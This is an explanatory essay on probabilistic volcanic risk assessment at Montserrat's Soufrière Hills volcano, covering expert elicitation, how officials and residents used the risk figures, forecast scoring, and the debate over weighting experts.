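The monitoring signals lowered the odds of an eruption within a year by only about a quarter. The experts were so unsure what the signals meant that the probability of the hidden state stayed close to 50%. The forecasts were also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points on the 32% figure.

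The network was more useful for finding out why the experts were uncertain. They had similar ideas of what a persistent regime implied, and judged it more than twice as likely as an episodic one, but they did not share an understanding of the episodic regime. When asked how probable the observed quiet and gas release would be in that regime, all but one gave a wide range centred on 50%. Three experts thought the ground movements showed a growing potential for eruption, while most of the others were unsure, perhaps because some believed the swelling was levelling off.

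Bayes' rule also let the researchers check individual answers. One expert put the probability of the observed gas pattern at 80% in a persistent regime and 20% in an episodic one. If the expert started from even odds, these figures imply an 80% chance that the regime was persistent, which matches the expert's direct answer. Another expert put the probability of the pattern at 50% in both regimes but gave an 85% chance that the regime was persistent. Evidence that is equally likely under both regimes should not change the estimate, so these answers are consistent if the expert started at 85%, but not if the expert started from even odds.

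Sheldrake and colleagues also compared the network with a simpler forecast. At the same meeting, the experts directly estimated a 67% chance that the next year would bring no collapse, no new dome growth and no magmatic explosion. The network gave a 68% chance of no eruption. Sheldrake and colleagues call the agreement promising but acknowledge that it raises the question of whether the network's extra complexity is worthwhile. Because both figures came from the same people, the agreement is evidence that the experts' answers were consistent but little evidence that they were right.

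The volcano did not erupt in the first two periods, although the network's combined probability of an eruption in them was 67%. Activity was still low in November 2024, though earthquakes had increased, according to Discover Montserrat's *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat's Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest* (2025). The lack of an eruption is not much evidence against the network, because it had a probability of one in three. With the first two periods ruled out and nothing else changed, the probabilities become about 61% for an eruption between 5 and 30 years after the elicitation and 39% for a later one.

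### Where the calculation can mislead

Multiplying the means of the inputs gives the right answer only if the inputs are independent, and at Montserrat some of them shared a cause. A pulse in the lava supply could trigger a collapse, and it apparently also raised the pressure inside the dome, which made surges larger. Suppose the chance of a collapse is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, and the chance that a flow or surge then reaches a village is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the two inputs vary independently, the average chance that a flow or surge reaches the village is 0.10. If a strong lava supply makes both inputs high and a weak supply makes both low, the average is 0.145, or 45% higher.

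Aspinall warns that variables left out of a question can create hidden links of this kind, and says analysts should look for them in advance and ask the experts about them. The 2013 elicitation shows how hard it is for experts to judge each piece of evidence separately. Those who thought the gas pointed to a growing potential for eruption tended to think the same of the earthquakes and ground movements. Two experts who took the gas as a sign that the persistent regime had ended also gave that regime a probability below 50% under every possible eruptive trend, even an escalating one. The network treated the trend as separate evidence, so it probably counted their opinion about the gas twice.

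A simulation also cannot include an event that nobody put on the tree. Because the probabilities at each fork add up to one, a missing event gets a probability of zero and the other branches absorb its share. The committee's limit of 10 to 30 scenarios kept the work manageable but favoured major hazards that the experts already had in mind. The analysts could add a branch for "something else", but they would have to use judgement to set its probability and imagine what the event was before they could calculate how many people it would kill.

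Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, says experts should openly make an assumption he calls "no unknown unknowns". Under this assumption, the expert chooses a random process to describe the hazard and then updates the probabilities only in response to the events that occur. An unknown unknown is information that would make the expert abandon that process. Rougier accepts the assumption for large explosive eruptions in Iceland. From a record of 12 in 289 years, he calculates a 4.2% chance of at least one in the next year. He also gives a 90% probability that his estimate will lie between 3.8% and 5.0% when he repeats the calculation in 30 years.

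The assumption is more plausible for a group of volcanoes with a long record than for a single volcano in an eruption unlike any in its written history. At Montserrat, the arrival of new magma could have changed the scientists' entire understanding of the eruption.

Even a good estimate can look more certain than it is when its range is left out. Aspinall explains that event trees for the public omitted the 90% ranges because including them made the picture too complicated to be helpful. Sparks and Aspinall calculated 5% and 95% bounds for their F-N curves but left them off the published graph for clarity. Such ranges can be wide. In the invented village, uncertainty about direction alone gives a 90% range from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 170. The Guadeloupe table gives a mean chance of eruption of 52% for 31 August 1976, with a 90% range from 11% to 93%.

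If officials have to decide at once and want to minimise expected deaths, the mean is enough. The range matters if they can wait for better evidence, but they can't tell from it whether waiting would help, since the experts may be just as unsure in a month. Rougier proposes asking experts for a 90% interval for the probability they will give at a specified later date. Officials gain little by waiting if that interval is narrow, but a short delay may be worthwhile if it is wide and includes the probability at which they would evacuate, provided people are safe in the meantime.

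The committee kept its basic method unchanged from 1997 so that a change in the calculated risk would reflect a change in the volcano rather than in the method. This made successive assessments easier to compare, but it also meant that a mistaken assumption could affect the whole series without causing a sudden change that might reveal it.

According to Aspinall and Wadge, each assessment was also valid only until the next significant event, because the experts had judged the probabilities for the conditions before it. The authorities evacuated the lower Belham Valley in October 2002, when the dome threatened to collapse to the northwest. On 12 July 2003 a huge collapse went east instead and removed the threat, and residents returned in August. The collapse immediately made the earlier risk figures for the valley useless. Until the experts met again and updated their assessment, officials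 depended on the observatory.

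## How the probabilities reached the authorities and what was done with them

After each meeting, the Scientific Advisory Committee issued a preliminary statement, usually saying whether the risk in the populated part of Montserrat had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. According to Aspinall and Wadge, two public reports followed within a few weeks: a summary of four or five pages and a full report with all the technical analysis.

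### Odds, ladders and curves

The reports gave the odds that the volcano would kill a person living in a given zone within a year, and the added risk to people working in particular places under set conditions. The committee put odds such as 1 in 1,000 in context by plotting them on a ladder beside published risks from everyday hazards and jobs. The ladder was popular with the authorities. Its logarithmic scale fitted very large and very small risks on one page, but could make a tenfold difference in danger look small.

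The scientists also expressed the odds in words, using a scale from the UK's Chief Medical Officer. *The management of a volcanic crisis at the Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (Sparks, 2009) lists the scale's bands. The last column of the table adds the odds from the committee's November 2016 meeting, taken from Discover Montserrat's *Highlights from the 21st SAC Report on Montserrat Volcanic Activity*. The zones come from a map introduced in 2008.

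| Band | Chance of death in a year | Estimates from November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than 1 in 100 | |
| Moderate | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | |
| Low | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | |
| Very low | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | |
| Minimal | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | Zone C: 1 in 110,000 |
| Below the listed bands | Less than 1 in 1 million | Zone B: 1 in 1.7 million; Zone A: 1 in 50 million |

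The risk was so small because no lava had emerged for six and a half years by then. Labels such as "low" can mislead when many people share a risk. If all of the island's roughly 5,000 residents faced a "low" risk of 1 in 1,000, the volcano would kill five of them a year on average. If they all faced Zone C's risk, it would kill an average of one every 22 years.

The committee published F-N curves for the population as a whole. The graph for May 2003 had one curve for the population as it was then distributed and another for a larger evacuated area, so officials could see how much a wider evacuation would reduce the risk. Rough curves for hurricanes and earthquakes let them compare the volcanic risk with the risk from those hazards.

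The graph did not include the costs of moving people. On the invented island described earlier, evacuating the village would prevent an average of 0.08 deaths a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. Officials would still have to decide whether that justified the evacuation. Aspinall and Wadge report that officials on Montserrat had not used formal cost-benefit analysis in such decisions.

### The deaths of 25 June 1997

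None of these reports existed in June 1997. Officials were using a system of seven small zones, introduced the year before and lettered from A, the most dangerous, to G. (The letters on the 2008 map mean something different.) While the dome was growing, people could enter most of the southern zones only briefly or not at all, and police manned checkpoints. Clay and colleagues judged that the system had succeeded in keeping the risk zones narrow in late 1996 and early 1997. But officials changed the maps often, and the zones were hard to explain and enforce.

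Scientists had been warning people in dangerous areas since October 1995, on the radio and at public meetings. In May and June 1997 they also told the authorities that keeping the airport open carried a serious risk. The authorities kept it open anyway, so the observatory stationed staff there to confirm from moment to moment that it was safe.

On 25 June part of the dome collapsed, and pyroclastic flows destroyed settlements between the volcano and the airport on the east coast. Everyone at the airport escaped, although a flow came within 100 metres of it. Clay and colleagues think luck may have helped, because a small, late change at the summit had sent the flow along a longer, less direct route. Elsewhere the flows killed nineteen people, all in zones that officials had closed.

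Nineteen is a better figure for the number of dead than the twenty that Sparks's slides give without explanation. Clay and colleagues report nineteen confirmed deaths in their evaluation for the British government, and Aspinall and Wadge give the same number.

According to the evaluation, people were in the closed zones partly because the eruption had built up slowly, with long quiet periods, and some islanders had come to ignore instructions. Haynes, Barclay and Pidgeon (2008), in *Whose reality counts?*, report that islanders blamed economic hardship and appalling conditions in the shelters. The researchers collected these explanations more than five years later from other residents, who could not know each victim's reasons. But the explanations fit the evaluation's finding that the authorities had not dealt effectively with the need for housing in the north.

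Clay and colleagues considered the British response a success compared with responses to many other disasters, but they called the period from September 1995 to June 1997 its least impressive part. Officials kept using Plymouth's facilities and the airport because the north was not ready to replace them. The island's government preferred to wait and see, and many British officials were content to do the same because it limited spending. The evaluators concluded that the strategy's outcome involved "an element of 'good fortune'". They also agreed with the scientists that the authorities should have given scientists a larger and more formal role in contingency planning.

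More accurate probabilities would probably not have kept the victims out of the areas where they died, since officials had already judged those areas too dangerous. Probabilities might have helped earlier by strengthening the case for building homes in the north before people needed them.

### The first risk figures

In July and August 1997, scientists at the observatory organised a wider but informal elicitation. Their assessment of 14 August set out the risks of staying in Salem, a town in the west of the island, and officials evacuated the town that month. Meanwhile, the British government was reconsidering how it obtained scientific advice. In December the scientists produced the first of a regular series of formal assessments.

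Sparks, then the observatory's chief scientist, recalls that the British aid ministry was considering whether to advise everyone to leave the island permanently. At a meeting in London around 11 December, senior officials and the government's chief scientist, Robert May, saw the new risk assessment, which rated the north as low risk. According to Sparks, the officials then dropped the idea of a permanent evacuation. The largest event of the eruption's first phase came about two weeks later and killed nobody.

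If Sparks is right, this was probably the most important effect of the risk figures. He was well placed to know, but he had also helped produce the figures. Clay and colleagues describe a smaller effect. Britain had already committed in September 1997 to helping people stay for as long as this was reasonably safe, and the December assessment indicated that the north was safe enough. The accounts are compatible because the commitment depended on the scientists' judgement of whether staying was safe.

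A Foreign Office statement gives Sparks some support, crediting the figures with enabling "a more rational plan" and helping officials plan lasting facilities in the north. The statement appears in *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, which the University of Bristol wrote to demonstrate the impact of research by Sparks and Aspinall, so it is not a neutral assessment.

Officials made only some of the advice they received compulsory. The Chief Medical Officer and the chief scientist urged everyone, especially children and people with asthma, to leave the Central Zone because of the ash. The authorities told residents about the danger and let them choose whether to leave. Clay and colleagues link this decision to slow progress in providing housing and other facilities in the north.

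### Linking decisions to advice

Aspinall and Wadge, who took part in the assessments, concede that few if any later decisions about zones can be tied directly to specific advice from the committee. The observatory, rather than the committee, recommended changes in the hazard level, and the authorities had no formal procedure for telling the committee why they had moved a boundary. Most decisions were consistent with the risks the committee had calculated, but this is fairly weak evidence of influence, because officials and the committee were watching the same dome and would often have reached similar conclusions independently.

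They also point out that several flows travelled further towards populated areas in later years and could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. Nobody has died in the eruption since June 1997. This suggests that monitoring, advice and enforcement worked well together, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the committee.

The link between the estimates and the decision is clearer for sand mining. The government wanted to know whether workers could safely export sand from the jetty at Plymouth. The committee used elicitation and flow models, and estimated that the workers' occupational risk would be 8 to 20 times that of workers in Britain's extractive industries. According to the University of Bristol, controlled exports went ahead as a result, but needed extra monitoring and safety measures.

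The same ratio could have been a reason to forbid the work. No rule settled the question because, as Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge, no authority on Montserrat or elsewhere had set a tolerable level of volcanic risk. A threshold would have made decisions more predictable, but it would have been hard to choose one that suited both a resident willing to accept some risk to stay at home and a government anxious to avoid deaths.

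### How officials and residents understood the numbers

The authorities evacuated the lower Belham Valley in October 2002. According to Sparks's slides, the scientists at the time estimated a 15% chance that pyroclastic flows would reach the area, apparently within six months, and a 70% chance of a collapse to the east. Some residents took the Governor to court over the evacuation. The valley's houses were still standing when the threat ended in July 2003.

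Haynes and colleagues were on the island during this evacuation. They interviewed 35 residents and 31 scientists and officials, and in 2004 they collected questionnaires from 173 residents. Most participants thought the danger had been immediate when the authorities ordered the evacuation. Some argued that four months without a flow showed the evacuation had been unnecessary.

Those four months were little evidence for or against the estimate. If the risk was spread evenly over six months, a 15% chance of a flow leaves about a 90% chance of four quiet months. Even over the full six months, the scientists put the chance that no flow would reach the valley at 85%. Yet 34% of the people surveyed thought that scientists had made a mistake if no volcanic activity followed an evacuation.

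The wording of the estimates, such as "High" and "between 1 and 30%", also puzzled residents, and some took "more than 1 in 100" to mean 1 in 100. Scientists thought officials had read their advice about the 2002 boundary too precisely. Officials replied that the scientists had not explained the uncertainties well and were trying to avoid liability. At meetings, Haynes and colleagues saw officials repeatedly misunderstand the same points, although the ministers they interviewed were satisfied with their own knowledge.

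More education about volcanoes would not have settled the disagreements. In the survey, 94% of respondents knew that nobody can outrun a pyroclastic flow, but those who knew more about the volcano were not consistently more likely to agree with the authorities. Many weighed the danger against what they would gain. For example, 44% found it tolerable to enter a closed area for three hours a day to look after a house, but only 15% found it tolerable to live there full time. Many of the island's officials also felt that the Chief Medical Officer's scale, and British views of acceptable risk, allowed too little scope for such judgements.

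Although most residents trusted the scientists, 65% thought they exaggerated the chance of volcanic activity. Haynes and colleagues also report that 57% thought the scientists' advice had proved justified in the long term. But the average score they give for that question is 2.53 out of 5, and it would have to be at least 2.71 if 57% had agreed. One of the figures may be wrong, or the question may have been worded negatively.

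### How models and boundaries shaped each other

In January 2007 another collapse sent flows down the Belham Valley, and a large dome still stood above it. Officials wanted to know where the boundary of the safe area was. Donovan and Oppenheimer argue that, over the next three months, modelling and policy choices shaped each other. They draw on the committee's reports and on 62 interviews with scientists, officials and residents. The interviews were mostly about the wider experience of living with the volcano.

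Earlier simulations had covered flows of up to about 6 km, but the request for a line meant the scientists now needed to know about flows that could travel 8 km or more and reach inhabited areas. They combined four flow models, which nobody had done before in a volcanic crisis, and simulated sideways blasts towards the northwest for the first time.

The choice of boundary between zones also affected the calculated risk. In February the committee estimated the individual risk in two areas and warned that the values depended heavily on the boundary between them. Individual risk is an average over everyone in a zone, so it depends on who is included. Suppose 100 people near a valley each have a 1 in 500 chance of being killed within a year, and 300 people further away each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. In a single zone, the average is about 1 in 1,900, which counts as "low" on the Chief Medical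 Officer's scale. If a boundary separates the two groups, the risk is "moderate" for the group near the valley and "very low" for the other.

Donovan and Oppenheimer write that the February assessment prompted officials to evacuate one area, which makes it an exception to Aspinall and Wadge's general picture. In March the new simulations showed that a sideways blast could reach further than an ordinary collapse of the same volume. The calculated risk rose because the models had changed, although the volcano had not become more dangerous. The scientists considered the increase real because they now understood the hazard better. They were right to use the new results, but the episode shows the limits of the committee's policy of keeping its method constant. They could have separated the effect of the new models from any change in the volcano by running the old and new models on the same dome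 and publishing both results.

The scientists were uneasy about how officials would use the lines. They called the lines very broad guidance, but also warned that the existing boundary had no margin of safety. That warning went beyond estimating the risk, because how large a margin people need depends partly on values. The dome stopped growing in April, and residents returned after another assessment in July.

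Scientists dealt with the problem more openly in the 2008 zone map. They used models to draw the boundaries, then used aerial photographs to decide which houses belonged on each side, within the models' margin of error. Residents had complained that one house could be open while the house next door was closed, and they appreciated the flexibility.

### Why advisers and decision makers had separate roles

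There are good reasons to keep estimating the risk separate from deciding on evacuation, even if the two roles influence each other. A volcanologist can estimate the chance that a family will die if it stays at home, but has no special authority to say whether staying is worth that risk. If the same people do both, they may be tempted to adjust the estimate to justify the decision. This pressure can be strong on a small island. One scientist told Donovan and Oppenheimer that a chief minister might have family, property or mining interests at stake, and the observatory's staff had to live among the people the evacuations affected.

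In practice, the public often could not tell who had decided what. In the survey by Haynes and colleagues, 53% of respondents were unclear about the responsibilities of scientists and officials, and one resident described a scientist as "the decision-maker". Scientists complained that politicians used the observatory to avoid blame for unpopular evacuations.

The separation can also go too far. The official evaluation found that the scientists had too little say in contingency planning before the deaths of June 1997. Advisers need to know which options officials are considering, or they may calculate the wrong risks. A sensible arrangement is for scientists to estimate the risk under several possible boundaries and for officials to choose one and explain why. The two F-N curves for May 2003 provided such estimates, but the authorities had no formal duty to choose between the boundaries and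 explain their choice.

### Words and odds since 2016

The committee's November 2025 statement, as published by Discover Montserrat, describes the danger only in words. It gives an assurance about warning signs before flows or explosions on the lower slopes, but it does not give the probability of such an event or the probability that one would come without warning, both of which a worker near the volcano needs to know.

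Readers can also mistake ordinary words for terms on the official scale. COMET quotes the committee's advice from December 2023 that the chance of explosions or pyroclastic flows within the next year "remains low". On the Chief Medical Officer's scale, "low" means a chance of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but the advice was about the chance of an eruption event, which the scale does not cover.

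The committee may still be calculating odds, although its 2025 statement gives none. The preliminary statement from the previous year's meeting, covered in Discover Montserrat's *Soufrière Hills Volcano Remains Low, Says Preliminary SAC 29 Report* (2024), also described the volcano's activity in words. The full report, which followed by February 2025, put the annual risk of death for a worker in Zone V, the closed area that includes Plymouth, at less than 3 in a million, according to Discover Montserrat. The committee compared this with the risk from hurricanes or regional earthquakes.

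These appear to be the latest published odds of death. They are less than a third of the 2016 odds for Zone C, even though Zone V contains the volcano. However, the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 figure assumes the current limits on access, so it would not apply to someone who moved back to Plymouth.

It is less certain that the committee still uses formal elicitation. Its experts answered questions under the classical model in October 2013, and Aspinall and Wadge describe the method as the committee's regular practice up to 2014. The published account of the 2025 figure leaves out how the committee arrived at it. The observatory's director gave a one-year forecast in 2026 that was precise enough to suggest a calculation, but it could have come from a statistical model rather than a panel of experts.

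## How well the forecasts and the weighting performed

The weights may not have helped even if the forecasts at Montserrat were good, because an unweighted average of the same experts' answers might have done as well. The forecasts have a published score, but the evidence about the weights comes mostly from other fields.

### The test of 110 forecasts

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the committee's scenario probabilities with what the volcano then did. Seventy-five were "life-critical", which presumably means the event could have killed people. They used the Brier skill score, a measure from weather forecasting of how much forecasts improve on a baseline. The counts in this table come from Aspinall (2013), *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, and the last row and the percentages are calculated from them.

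| Forecasts | Positive score | Zero or negative score | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 | 84 | 26 | 76% |
| 75 life-critical | 61 | 14 | 81% |
| 35 others | 23 | 12 | 66% |

Aspinall and Wadge put the share for life-critical forecasts at 83 per cent, and Aspinall gives the same figure, but 61 out of 75 is 81 per cent. The choice of baseline matters much more than this discrepancy.

The Brier score of a single forecast is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Aspinall's baseline score is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall frequency of the event. This is the average score of someone who always forecasts ō. The skill score is then

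skill = (baseline score − forecast score) / baseline score

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than the baseline scores below zero.

In Aspinall's example of a typical question, the committee's median probability that the next significant development, within a year, will be the return of lava was 34.1 per cent. The Brier score for this forecast is 0.341², or 0.116, if lava does not return, and 0.659², or 0.434, if it does. The skill score depends on the frequency chosen for the baseline.

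| Baseline frequency | Skill if lava does not return | Skill if lava returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | −0.74 |
| 30% | 0.45 | −1.07 |
| 10% | −0.29 | −3.83 |

Aspinall and Wadge call their baseline "uninformed", but neither they nor Aspinall give the frequencies they used. If "uninformed" meant 50 per cent, any forecast on the right side of 50 per cent would earn a positive score. In that case, if one in six of the scenarios happened, someone who knew nothing about volcanoes and gave every scenario a 49 per cent chance would have had positive skill on 83 per cent of them.

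A baseline taken from past frequencies would be harder to beat, but counting the forecasts with positive skill scores can still mislead. Suppose an event happens in one year out of ten, and a forecaster gives it a 25 per cent chance every year. The baseline score is 0.09. In each of the nine quiet years the forecaster scores 0.0625, which counts as positive skill, even though a forecast of 10 per cent would have scored 0.01. In the year with the event the forecaster scores 0.5625. The forecaster therefore shows positive skill in nine of the ten years but averages 0.1125, which is 25 per cent worse than the baseline.

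The published percentages therefore can't show how accurate the forecasts were. An average score over all 110 forecasts would be more informative, as would a list of the probabilities and outcomes, which would let readers check whether events given a 10 per cent chance happened about a tenth of the time. Aspinall notes that the 14 life-critical failures include some important life-threatening scenarios and adds the word "cautious". He may mean that the experts overestimated some dangers, which would be more forgivable than underestimating them, but the counts don't show whether the errors were overestimates or underestimates.

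### Repeated forecasts and rare events

The 110 forecasts were also not independent tests. The committee usually considered 10 to 30 scenarios at a meeting, so 110 forecasts would come from only about four to eleven meetings. A single quiet year would make the forecasts of a large collapse, an explosion and a sideways blast all look good. Because the committee often met every six months but forecast a year ahead, the same quiet months could count towards two sets of forecasts.

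If the 110 forecasts were independent, the margin of error on the 76 per cent would be about 8 percentage points. If they came in ten batches, with all the forecasts in a batch succeeding or failing together, it would be about 26 points. The true margin is probably between the two.

Some forecasts are hard to score because a major event partway through the year makes the other probabilities outdated. Aspinall lists defining forecast questions "that can't drop dead" as one of the method's open problems. Asking which development will come first partly avoids this problem, because any significant event settles the question.

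The record provides almost no evidence about the rarest dangers. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has a 98 per cent probability of not occurring in 20 years. If the annual chance is 1 in 100, that probability is still 82 per cent. Twenty years without the event therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1, although the higher estimate implies ten times as many expected deaths.

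The Brier score hardly penalises errors in small probabilities, so a forecaster could understate the probability of every rare catastrophe by a factor of ten and still get an excellent score. On average, an error adds a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasting 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100 adds 0.00008, while forecasting 40 per cent when the truth is 50 per cent adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much.

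### The explosion of September 1996

The test may not cover the hardest years, because Aspinall and Wadge attribute the 110 forecasts to the committee, which dates from 2003. Some forecasts from before 2003 can be checked individually.

Three weeks before the explosion, the experts put the chance of an explosive eruption within six months at 8 per cent. Against a 50 per cent baseline, that forecast has a Brier skill score of −2.4. It would have scored 0.97 if there had been no explosive eruption in that time. The explosion is evidence for a hypothetical forecast of 30 per cent over the experts' 8 per cent, but only by a ratio of 3.75 to one.

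The more serious failure came in the three weeks after the elicitation, when nobody recognised the build-up to the explosion. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory later associated the explosion and some of the largest pyroclastic flows with lava supply rates of up to 700,000 cubic metres a day, compared with a usual rate of about 200,000. The scientists also came to agree that long periods of pyroclastic flows make an explosion more likely, because the flows remove weight from the magma below. An expert who had known this in August might have raised their estimate of the probability of an explosion as the flows continued.

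Estimating the probability of an event over six months was a separate task from giving short-term warning of one. An elicitation can give a reasonable six-month probability and still leave officials unprepared when an event occurs. Frequent updates help only if someone knows which changes in the volcano should alter the estimate.

In March 1997 the observatory judged that the scenarios the scientists had considered most likely had "proved to be fairly accurate". As they had expected, the main hazard had been pyroclastic flows on the open eastern side of the crater. They thought the most probable activity over the next few months was more flows down the Tar River valley. The flows that killed nineteen people that June went elsewhere, but this does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, because the valley where flows are most likely may not be the one where they do the most harm.

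### The collapse of December 1997

The forecasts for Galway's Wall, on the south side of the crater, can be tested over a longer period. By March 1997 much of the wall had crumbled slowly, as the scientists expected, and they had sharply reduced the probability of a catastrophic failure. They still disagreed about the threat of a sideways blast. Nine months later, the ground around the wall collapsed in the largest event of the eruption's first phase.

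The observatory's March overview gives neither the reduced probability nor the period it covered, so the forecast cannot be scored. The scientists had reason to lower the probability, but the dome kept growing, and by December a large lobe stood above what was left of the wall. Anyone still relying on the March estimate would have been reassured by a judgement made before this growth.

The same overview correctly identified the area around the White River, towards the village of St Patrick's, as being at increasing risk from pyroclastic flows. On 26 December an avalanche of rock ran down the White River valley to the sea. Part of the dome then collapsed, and the resulting flows and surges destroyed St Patrick's.

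The scientists had also discussed this kind of event shortly beforehand. They met in Antigua from 2 to 5 December, and their assessment of 18 December covered collapses of both the dome and the older volcano around it. They noted that a landslide had set off a violent surge at Mount St Helens in 1980, and that a surge at Bezymianny in Kamchatka had travelled more than 7 km in May 1997, 41 years after the volcano's dome began to grow. They wrote that nobody understood what caused some of these surges, which made their probabilities particularly hard to estimate.

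Earthquakes gave some warning in the day and a half before the collapse, but their strength was a poor guide to its size. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Scientific Report 81* (1998), a swarm of small earthquakes began on the afternoon of 24 December and intensified until, by 8 pm on Christmas Day, the shocks had merged into a continuous tremor. The tremor peaked at about 11 pm and then weakened until the collapse at 3 am. At one monitoring station, even the largest shocks were about a tenth as strong as those of early November.

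Nobody was hurt. Montserrat's Emergency Department reported in *Montserrat Today* (1998) that all the affected areas were in the exclusion zone and that officials had already evacuated them. The north was also unharmed, consistent with an official statement in *Montserrat Today* on 11 December that the risk there was "currently very low". But the collapse went south-west, and a similar one on the northern side would probably have done far more harm.

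The casualty forecast from the Antigua meeting also looks good, though the outcome is only weak evidence of its accuracy. Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, put the chance of no further deaths within six months at about 90 per cent, and nobody died. They published the report after the collapse but based it on probabilities from early December. Six months without a death would also have been unsurprising if the true chance had been 70 or 99 per cent.

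Baxter and colleagues also ran their simulation with two sets of upper limits on the probabilities of the volcanic events. Switching from one set to the other raised the estimated chance of at least one death only from 9 to 13 per cent, but raised that of 50 or more deaths from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. Events in the following six months could not show which of the last two figures was more accurate, though the difference would have mattered a great deal to a government planning for a mass-casualty disaster.

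### Surprises and near misses

Aspinall and Wadge write that no hazard had surprised the scientists and none had exceeded the range of sizes and intensities in their scenarios. The claim fits the events of 1996 and 1997 if "surprise" means a kind of event the scientists had not considered, because they had listed an explosion before September 1996 and a collapse of the old volcano before December 1997. It would not be true if "surprise" included failing to see an event coming.

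Avoiding surprises in the narrower sense is an achievement, since disasters often begin with an event that nobody listed. But the scientists could make such surprises less likely by listing a wider range of events. Their scenarios in December 1997 ran up to the largest plausible event of each type, including an explosion 100 times as intense as any so far, and an eruption could hardly have exceeded that range. Judging the forecasts therefore also requires knowing how much probability the scientists gave to the events that happened.

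The list of causes was less complete than the list of events. Sparks and Aspinall report that rain of more than 80 mm an hour accompanied two of the largest collapses, of 20 million cubic metres in March 2000 and 45 million in July 2001. A forecaster watching only the lava supply would have underestimated the danger on those days. Officials also had a different impression of how complete the scenarios were, and complained more than once that the scientists had not told them something might happen.

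The record might have looked worse if a few events had gone differently. In June 1997 the observatory occupied a rented house outside the exclusion zone, about 6.5 km from the volcano and 300 m from the Belham Valley. When a vigorous explosion began on 28 June, Aspinall, then chief scientist, told twelve of the sixteen staff to leave the building. Some scientists feared that an explosion might empty the conduit, tap the reservoir below and become far larger, though others thought this implausible.

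Aspinall and Woo later estimated how close the volcano had come to this. They compared the volume of magma each explosion threw out with the volume of the conduit, whose width they treated as uncertain. The table gives the probability that each explosion emptied the conduit down to the reservoir, about 5 km below the surface.

| Explosion | Probability of reaching the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Largest of September and October 1997 | 6% |
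| 17 September 1996 | 16% |
| 8 January 2010 | 28% |

These are not probabilities of a catastrophe. The explosion of January 2010 may have reached the reservoir without growing larger, and magma flowing up from below might have stopped the process anyway. But an explosion with about twice the volume could have sent a flow close to the observatory's 1997 building. The scientists' record contains no explosion that large, but the volcano may have been capable of one.

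Near misses provide evidence about events too rare to appear in a short record, but someone has to judge how near each miss was. Here that judgment depends on the width of the conduit, one of the quantities the experts knew least about.

### Whether weighting the experts helped

Aspinall and Wadge compare the pooled forecasts only with the uninformed baseline, so none of this shows whether the weights improved the forecasts. There seems to be no published comparison with equal weights for Montserrat. In principle, the analysts could easily make one by pooling the experts' original answers again with equal weights and scoring both versions against the same outcomes.

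Comparing the scores of the weighted and equal-weighted pools would probably be inconclusive. If a group of events each had a true probability of 20 per cent, and the weighted pool gave 20 per cent while the equal-weighted pool gave 30, the weighted pool's Brier score would be better by 0.01 on average. The difference on a single forecast would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. It would take roughly 250 independent forecasts for the average difference to be twice its standard error, and Montserrat has 110 forecasts, many of them related.

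The main evidence on the weighting comes from cross-validation, in which researchers calculate the weights from some of a panel's seed questions and test the weighted pool on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights using 80 per cent of the seed questions, scored the pool on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the results over every possible split of that size.

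On questions that had not been used to set the weights, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, measured by the product of the calibration and information scores. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. When the researchers used the same questions to set and test the weights, performance weights won in 32 of the 33 studies, so testing on new questions removed some but not all of the apparent advantage.

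The performance-weighted pool's advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, it had about twice the information score of the equal-weighted pool but only about three-quarters of its calibration score. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. An engineer who needs a usable estimate of a quantity may accept it, while officials worried about a flow reaching a village may prefer the wider range because they want the forecast to include extreme outcomes.

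The individual tests in such a study are also very noisy. With ten seed questions, each split leaves only two for testing. If one true answer falls on each side of the median and both are within the 90% range, the calibration score is 0.94. If one of them instead falls just below the 5% quantile, the score drops to 0.19. Averaging over all the splits reduces the noise, but the splits reuse the same ten questions, so the average is less informative than a test with more questions.

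### The critics and Cooke's replies

An earlier test was less favourable to performance weighting. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, Clemen (2008) removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the remaining questions and used them to predict the answer to the missing one. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of fourteen studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well by chance about one time in five.

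Cooke replied that leaving out single questions is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose an expert does very badly on one question and well on the others. Leaving out the bad question raises that expert's score, so they have more influence on the question they got wrong than on any other. This objection has some force because the calibration score is calculated from the whole set of answers, but the test takes those answers from pools with different weights. However, leaving out a fifth of the ten questions creates a milder version of the same problem, and leaving out more makes the weights less reliable, so no split avoids both difficulties.

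Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued more broadly, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to build. If the differences between experts' scores are mostly due to luck, the analyst is better off weighting the experts equally.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts, using answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which removes any lasting difference between members. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, with significance levels from one in a million to one in a trillion.

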